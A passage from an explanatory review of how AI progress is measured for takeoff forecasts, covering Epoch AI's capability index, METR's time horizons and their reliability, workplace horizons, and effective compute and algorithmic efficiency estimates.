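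He gives more weight to how people choose benchmarks. Designers want tests that separate the current best models, so the tests change along with the models. If real progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, scores on the new tests would still rise quickly, and progress could look steady. The slopes correct for this only to the extent that they are estimated accurately, since a steep slope means that a large rise in score needs only a small rise in capability.

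There is some reason to doubt those estimates, because the penalty on large slopes may make recent progress look faster than it was. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty. If a new benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fit puts it at 1.5, a rise from 27% to 73% counts as 1.33 units instead of 1, so progress looks a third faster. Nobody knows whether the unpenalised slopes are right, and the penalty exists because sparse data can produce wild estimates. The current ECI replaces the penalty with a statistical assumption that still pulls slopes towards a typical value but lets the data determine how strongly. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. However, its 90% intervals don't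 account for the chance that the logistic curve is wrong.

Ho and colleagues defend the simple model mainly by its results. Its rankings match what users experience, and it explains about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also refitted it 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The growth rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so the trend does not depend on a handful of benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks at random would not reveal a bias that most of them share, which is the kind of bias Lewis complains about.

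Ho and colleagues also checked for the effect of developers training their models to do well on well-known tests. They compared benchmarks whose results AI companies report with benchmarks the companies do not report. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

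The claim about impressiveness is harder to defend. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more striking than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the index puts the first at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, and that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few results exist from that period. Both explanations are plausible, but if public impressions can be that far off, they are weak evidence that equal gaps on the index represent equal differences in capability.

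### Several skills behind one number

Two models with the same index score can have different abilities. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less than a point apart. Both scored 78% on a set of competition maths problems, but on FrontierMath GPT-5 mini scored 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to score higher than the index predicts on coding and lower on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two dimensions account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the general index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", for strong coding combined with weak vision and maths.

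The mix of benchmarks affects which models rank highest. If Epoch AI added a dozen difficult coding tests, models that are good at coding would rise in the index even if no model had changed. Part of an apparent speedup could likewise come from benchmark designers shifting towards the skills that developers are currently improving.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method for maths and software engineering, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates models' capabilities from their scores in one field. This shows where a model's strengths lie. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of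 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The separate indices cannot show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at coding, because the method scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

A fuller solution gives every model several capabilities at once. In the summer of 2026, a group of researchers refitted the index with four. In their version the predicted score depends on

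a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ - d

where the θs are a model's four abilities, the a's are the weights a benchmark places on them, and d is its difficulty. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. The four abilities that emerged were roughly abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and old-fashioned question answering. This version predicted scores it had not seen much better than a single number did. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human test-takers in the data, who find easy many of the puzzles that models find hard.

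The extra detail requires more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and at first repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of four abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers assumed that skilled people do at least as well as less skilled ones and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is sensible for ranking models, but it makes the result less useful for judging takeoff speed because it builds some progress into the estimates before any scores are considered. Four abilities also give four rates of progress, and combining them into one overall rate requires deciding how much each ability counts.

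### What the index can do, and what happens near the top

The ECI is most useful for comparing models that never took the same tests and for tracking the frontier over more years than any single benchmark can cover. A model that does much better on one benchmark than its ECI score predicts may have been trained for that kind of task, and a change in the index's slope is a reason to look for a cause. Ho and colleagues also use the scale to estimate how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

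A model's score depends on the version of the index. Epoch AI warns that a score can shift when new data arrive for other models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the public ECI, while Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives it 179.4 on Anthropic's in-house version. Subtracting a score on one version from a score on the other would be meaningless.

A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

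The index needs benchmarks that are hard but not impossible for the best models. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, but the easy ones contribute almost nothing to the comparison of two frontier models. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a rise from 97% to 98.5% implies a gain of about 3.4 ECI points, as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few faulty questions or a different prompt could easily shift a score by 1.5 percentage points, so the measurement is much noisier when scores are near 100%.

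Perfect scores are a further problem. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally implies infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore records it as 99.9%, which on such a test would put the model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would put it only 22 points above. A model's other results pull its estimate back towards them, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters. Faulty questions, like those in MMLU, keep the highest achievable score below 100%. The formula assumes that scores can approach 100%, so it underestimates every system that has reached that lower limit.

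To avoid relying on such results, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it gives a model an ECI score. A future model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no ECI score until someone tested it on harder ones.

Nearly every model fails a new benchmark at first, and when all the scores are near zero, it is hard to tell how difficult the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A model that does well on one of them may then get too much credit, and its score may fall as more results come in. When only a few hard benchmarks are left, the best models' scores also depend heavily on which skills those benchmarks test. If most of them test maths, rapid progress in maths will look like rapid progress across all skills.

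## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of skilled human work, a familiar unit, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave two reasons for sorting tasks by length. AI agents, models that act through tools such as a command line, seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time a human expert needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

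### From human times to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the length is two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

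The AI then attempts each task several times, and an automatic check marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = logistic(β × (ln h - ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from AI scores. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with a slope of 1, doubling the task's length halves the odds.

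### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one, so that horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows three hypothetical models that all have a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Task length | Success, slope 2 | Success, slope 1 | Success, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% | 59% |
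| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is 2 hours for the first model, 1 hour for the second and 15 minutes for the third. Someone who has to rely on every answer would want the first model. The third might still be better for someone who can easily check results and discard the failures, because it completes a third of the 16-hour tasks.

Real models have fairly shallow slopes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (METR's report, quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*), which implies a slope of about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, so its slope was nearer 0.6.

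A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements.

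*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that the logistic shape is only a convenience. The study applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a simpler assumption, that the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans. The two approaches ranked models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, which means it failed more short tasks than a constant risk of failure per minute would predict.

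Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon. The formula gives 2.4 minutes for the imaginary model with a slope of 1, but nobody can measure a 99% horizon properly yet. In a note for METR, a main author on the 2025 paper estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

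### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. Separate jobs don't add up to a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

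The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, repeated attempts by the same model at the same task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Running a model again therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

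The human in the comparison is new to the work. METR designs its tasks to require no background knowledge, and it advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. According to Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. The contractors also fail often enough that their horizon is only about 1.5 hours, so an AI with a longer horizon is not necessarily superhuman.

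Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar in maths and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. An estimate from the same source put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. If price is a fair guide to the hours involved, a buyer could learn very little about those jobs from a model's time horizon.

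Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI takes over. A better agent may need help half as often, but if each problem takes twice as long to sort out, its supervisor saves no time. Researchers have to measure the supervisor's time to find the saving, as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did in a small pilot. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The result covers only one task, but it is much closer to what a research manager wants to know than either model's horizon.

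### The record up to May 2026

The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. By August 2025, the horizon seemed to be growing faster than that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

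In early 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The time horizons of recent models on this version doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*. The post warns that this pace might reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, an area AI companies focus on. The ECI also began rising faster in 2024, but both accelerations may result from how the tests were built.

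In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours just two and a half months after its predecessor's release, and Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, many of those had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured, and the model was close to saturating the whole suite. The result was therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 improved on earlier models, but poor evidence of the size of the improvement.

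In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite took a person longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the curve was largely extrapolated for a model that could do most of the tasks.

### The November 2026 update

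METR published a successor to the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues supplement the horizon with METR's capability index, the MCI. Researchers can use an index to compare models without converting their ability into hours, which is useful once tasks become too long or expensive to time people on.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes a suite of tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than before. It reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months. It attributes that figure to METR's original chart, which had a headline figure of seven months, but four months fits the pace of recent models.

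Results were weaker on work that requires judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

Training is one likely reason for the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This works well in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR's original tasks all had automatic checks, so they covered the work that is easiest to train on. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects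 trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The time horizon could keep doubling at the same rate while the judgment needed to run a research programme improves at a different rate that nobody has measured.

### How reliable are the horizons?

The choice of tasks causes the most uncertainty, and METR says it often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the fall came from a handful of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and the model seems unusually good at that type of problem.

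A developer could also raise its models' time horizon without seeing the test questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of the tasks covering most of the range from one minute to 16 hours. Only 14 of the tasks behind the original chart took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and most of those are exercises in cybersecurity or machine learning. A company that bought or generated similar exercises for training could move up the chart faster than its models improved at software work in general. The post shows that this would be easy but does not show that any company has done it.

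The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four, so the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. A rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

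Counting failed attempts has the opposite effect, because a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. METR ignores these attempts when it calculates task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data and found that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another.

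But in every version of that analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up a logarithmic chart without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger testers. The time estimates for long tasks also rely most on guesswork, so a consistent mistake in them could distort the apparent speedup in 2025.

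Even if the doubling time is correct, each doubling may not be an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can be steeper in some places than in others. They found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling in that range is an easier step than elsewhere. On tasks not used for fitting, their method predicted success better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for today's best models.

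Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability on its tasks well even where its labels in hours and minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the current ones.

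### How the horizon can become infinite

If difficulty stops rising with length, the horizon can grow without limit. For example, an AI's log-odds of success might be 4 on a one-minute task (a 98% success rate) and fall by some penalty each time the task doubles in length. Better memory and error correction might then reduce that penalty by the same amount every year.

| Year | Penalty per doubling of length | 50% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
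|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 32 minutes | 4% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 hours | 21% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 17 hours | 61% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 17,500 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | 98% |

The horizon goes from 17 hours to nearly nine working years in one year, and a year later it is infinite, because success no longer falls to 50% at any task length. The same AI's success rate on an eight-hour task rises by only 8 percentage points in that last year. An agent that never loses track of a long project would be far more useful than one that does, but its ability is still finite, even though a chart of its horizon would look like explosive growth.

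The same would happen if AI matched human experts on tasks of every length and the test counted a success whenever an expert would also succeed. The METR note describes this as a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. This limit is a serious drawback for measuring takeoff, because the scale would end at about human level, where takeoff begins.

It is very hard to estimate when that might happen. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. If each took 5% less time, they would need 80 months, and at a constant pace the horizon would never become infinite. Yet in these three cases the first five doublings would take 16, 18 and 20 months, differences that could easily fall within METR's error bars. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the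 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a parameter like this in its forecasts. According to the METR note, changing it can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The data so far contain little sign that the penalty for longer tasks is disappearing. When METR compared several ways of fitting the curve, a single slope shared by all models best predicted unseen results. With a fixed slope, a model of any finite ability has a finite time horizon.

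### Is time the right unit?

The exponential growth in the time horizon may have more to do with how long tasks take people than with how AI improves. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. Someone who knows the times tables answers 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who doesn't may need a minute. A doctoral student might finish in an hour an exam question that would take an educated amateur weeks. Research on human testing supports this, since completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution and a more able person typically finishes faster by a constant factor. If Lewis is right, steady gains in AI's ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

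A task's length would then depend on who does it, because a task that takes METR's contractors two hours would take one hour for people who work twice as fast.

Lewis also considers the reply that time is the true measure of ability, because employers pay for labour by the hour and an AI that can do a week-long project replaces more labour than one that can only do a day-long project. He answers that the same logic must apply to people. A mathematician would then be many orders of magnitude better at maths than a five-year-old, and an AI could be a hundred times better than the average expert and still be nowhere near the best. He asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

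The reply is convincing for questions about labour, such as when AI could take over month-long programming projects, provided the projects resemble the test tasks. For claims about the growth of ability itself, a logarithmic axis is safer, because the line on it bends only when the doubling time changes.

### Test horizons and workplace horizons

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs but a failure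 rate of 75% for complex coding of inference, the process of running a trained model.

Naam used the two companies' data to argue that forecasts based on test horizons are badly wrong. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at an 80% success rate, he calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those at either company. He also extrapolated from the ECI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That was 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes for Google's.

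The twelve-minute and 46% figures are closer than they look. If both describe the same agents, they imply a 50% horizon of about two hours and a slope of about 0.6, close to Opus 4.6's slope on METR's tasks. On that curve, the agents would still complete about one in five tasks that take three working days. Agents can do some tasks of that length long before they can do them reliably, which helps explain how OpenAI could announce, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

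Naam records three objections to his comparison. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. The conversion does magnify errors, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 33-fold gap. At 5 points per doubling, that gap corresponds to about 25 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate since 2023. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could matter for a forecast about the best AI anywhere, but the 33-fold and 41-fold figures compare each company's workplace results with estimates for matching models.

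The third objection, that some workplace tasks are impossible, could explain much more. Staff may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a hopeless idea work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, these impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

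OpenAI's horizons are also based on how long tasks take researchers who know the project, whereas METR's are based on how long tasks take outsiders. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times as fast as outsiders, as METR's engineers were on their own code, that difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Nobody has published either the speed difference at OpenAI or the share of impossible tasks, so these calculations show only that the gap could shrink a lot.

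Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer this way. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference in how time is measured, or in the share of impossible tasks, would not explain the slower growth, but a change in the work might. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, so a three-hour task in October may have been harder for an agent than a three-hour task in June. METR gives every model the same tasks, which makes its trend easier to interpret even though the tasks are less like real work.

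## Using effective compute as the measure

Benchmark scores, index points and time horizons all depend on which tasks the evaluators chose. Effective compute depends much less on that choice, because it mainly describes what developers put into an AI system. It is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since a reference year. If one operation now achieves what took three in 2020, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3×10^26 "2020-FLOP", the unit in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson splits effective compute into three factors: the money spent on the run, the operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms.

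To estimate the efficiency factor, researchers choose a result, such as a benchmark score, and work out how much less compute it takes to reach now than in the past. If a result that took 900 units of compute two years ago takes 100 today, algorithms have become nine times as efficient, which is a gain of a factor of three per year.

If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. Growing 10,000-fold then takes t years, where 12^t = 10,000, so t = ln 10,000 / ln 12, or about 3.7 years. Growing 100-fold takes half as long, because 10,000 is 100 × 100. These rates are realistic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10×.

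### Davidson's compute gap

Davidson assumes that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform rises with the effective compute used to train it. The length of takeoff then depends on how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute grows across that gap. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, measure both in powers of ten. In the median case, the gap is 3.5 powers of ten and effective compute grows by 1.3 powers of ten a year, so takeoff lasts about three years. A gap of 1 with growth of 2 a year takes six months, and a gap of 8 with growth of 0.5 a year takes 16 years.

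The median speed is higher than the past decade's speed of about 1 a year because Davidson expects AI to help with AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that this research would go 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The gap between the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is much harder to estimate, because nobody has trained the latter. Davidson's median estimate for AI that can do every task was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3×10^24, so the gap could span at most 12 powers of ten. He doubted that AI could do 20% of tasks with less than 10^27, which reduced the maximum to nine. A lower requirement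 for doing every task would narrow the gap. With a median of 10^31, his probability of a takeoff in under a year rises from about 25% to 40%.

Within those limits he relied on analogies. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling both a model's size and its training data takes about ten times the compute. If no amount of training would enable a chimpanzee to do 20% of human tasks, the gap between an AI that can do 20% of them and one that can do them all might be only 10×. Automating only part of a job is also hard because its tasks depend on one another, so an AI that can take over a fifth of the work may not be far from one that can take over all of it.

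Other considerations point to a wide gap. If AI can learn the easiest tasks from one-second attempts but needs year-long attempts for the hardest, each piece of feedback on the hardest tasks takes 30 million times as long. AI is also far better suited to some tasks than others. Language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others required, and Davidson expects tasks across the economy to vary more than benchmarks do. His best guess for the gap was 10,000×, but the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the framework describes his distribution as running from 10× to a billion.

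### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024). The paper used data on hundreds of past language models to fit a formula relating a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and date. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold each year, but a later recalculation put the 95% interval at 1.5× to 64×. The formula also treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient. The developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

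In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues used benchmark results instead. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability on average. They also found that frontier models were gaining about 0.30 units a year beyond what their extra compute would explain. A year of better algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6.

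The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to measure how much capability extra compute adds, and each family had only four models. The estimate is 4× a year with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because extra compute added less capability in that family, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×.

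Higher figures come from fitting a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method and reports 16× to 60× per year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that takeoff will be sudden and catastrophic. Such lines often pass through only a few models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 240 million times (5^12) in a year.

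That example is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In it, Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 paper and the ECI paper, gives a best guess that efficiency improves by about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The table shows how takeoff varies across that range if training compute grows 4× a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gap of 100× | Gap of 10,000× | Gap of 100,000,000× |
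|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 3× | 1.9 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 50× | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |

Takeoff is 2.5 times as fast at the top of Ho's range as at the bottom. The size of the gap matters more, since the widest gap here takes four times as long to cross as the narrowest.

The efficiency rate also determines where today's systems are on the axis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. A run of that size in 2025 counts as about 2×10^28 2020-FLOP if algorithms had improved 3× a year since 2020, and as 10^31 if they had improved 10× a year. The second figure is about 400 times the first, a difference equal to roughly two-thirds of Davidson's best-guess gap on a logarithmic scale.

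Estimates that agree may not support one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. Two concern training, but the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models. Its estimate of 3× a year comes from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

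Efficiency also varies between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. Someone who knows only the size and date of a training run could therefore misjudge the model's capability by more than the gap between one year's frontier models and the next year's.

### Gains that grow with scale

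Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and by about the same factor at every model size tested. The exception was the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

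When they extended that trend to about 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to the transformer gave a gain of about 350×. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scale, multiplied that by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by another 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,400×, compared with 22,000× by the 2024 paper's method. On this account, most of the measured progress came from applying more compute to two ideas. A developer limited to 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20×.

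The yearly rate of algorithmic progress then depends on which algorithm is the reference. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with more compute each time. The transformer's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because its advantage grows with scale, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't rise at all. Both figures are correct, so a claim about algorithmic progress means little without a stated reference.

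These results extrapolate from models of at most 29 million parameters, and the trend has to hold over about five more powers of ten in compute. Other small-scale evidence points to slower progress than 3× a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses data from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible, and reports a gain of about 1.6× a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12× and newer designs by 3.7×, and the newest design and dataset together gained 1.57× a year over the oldest pair. But if gains grow with scale, they will be smaller in small experiments, so neither result settles the rate at the frontier.

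The dispute matters most if the growth of compute slows. With compute fixed, algorithms would take about 8 years to cross a 10,000× gap if they kept improving at 3× a year, and nearly 20 years at 1.6×. Ho thinks scale cannot be the whole explanation, because models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. He suspects the cause was better data, which may depend less on scale.

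### Distillation, reinforcement learning and thinking time

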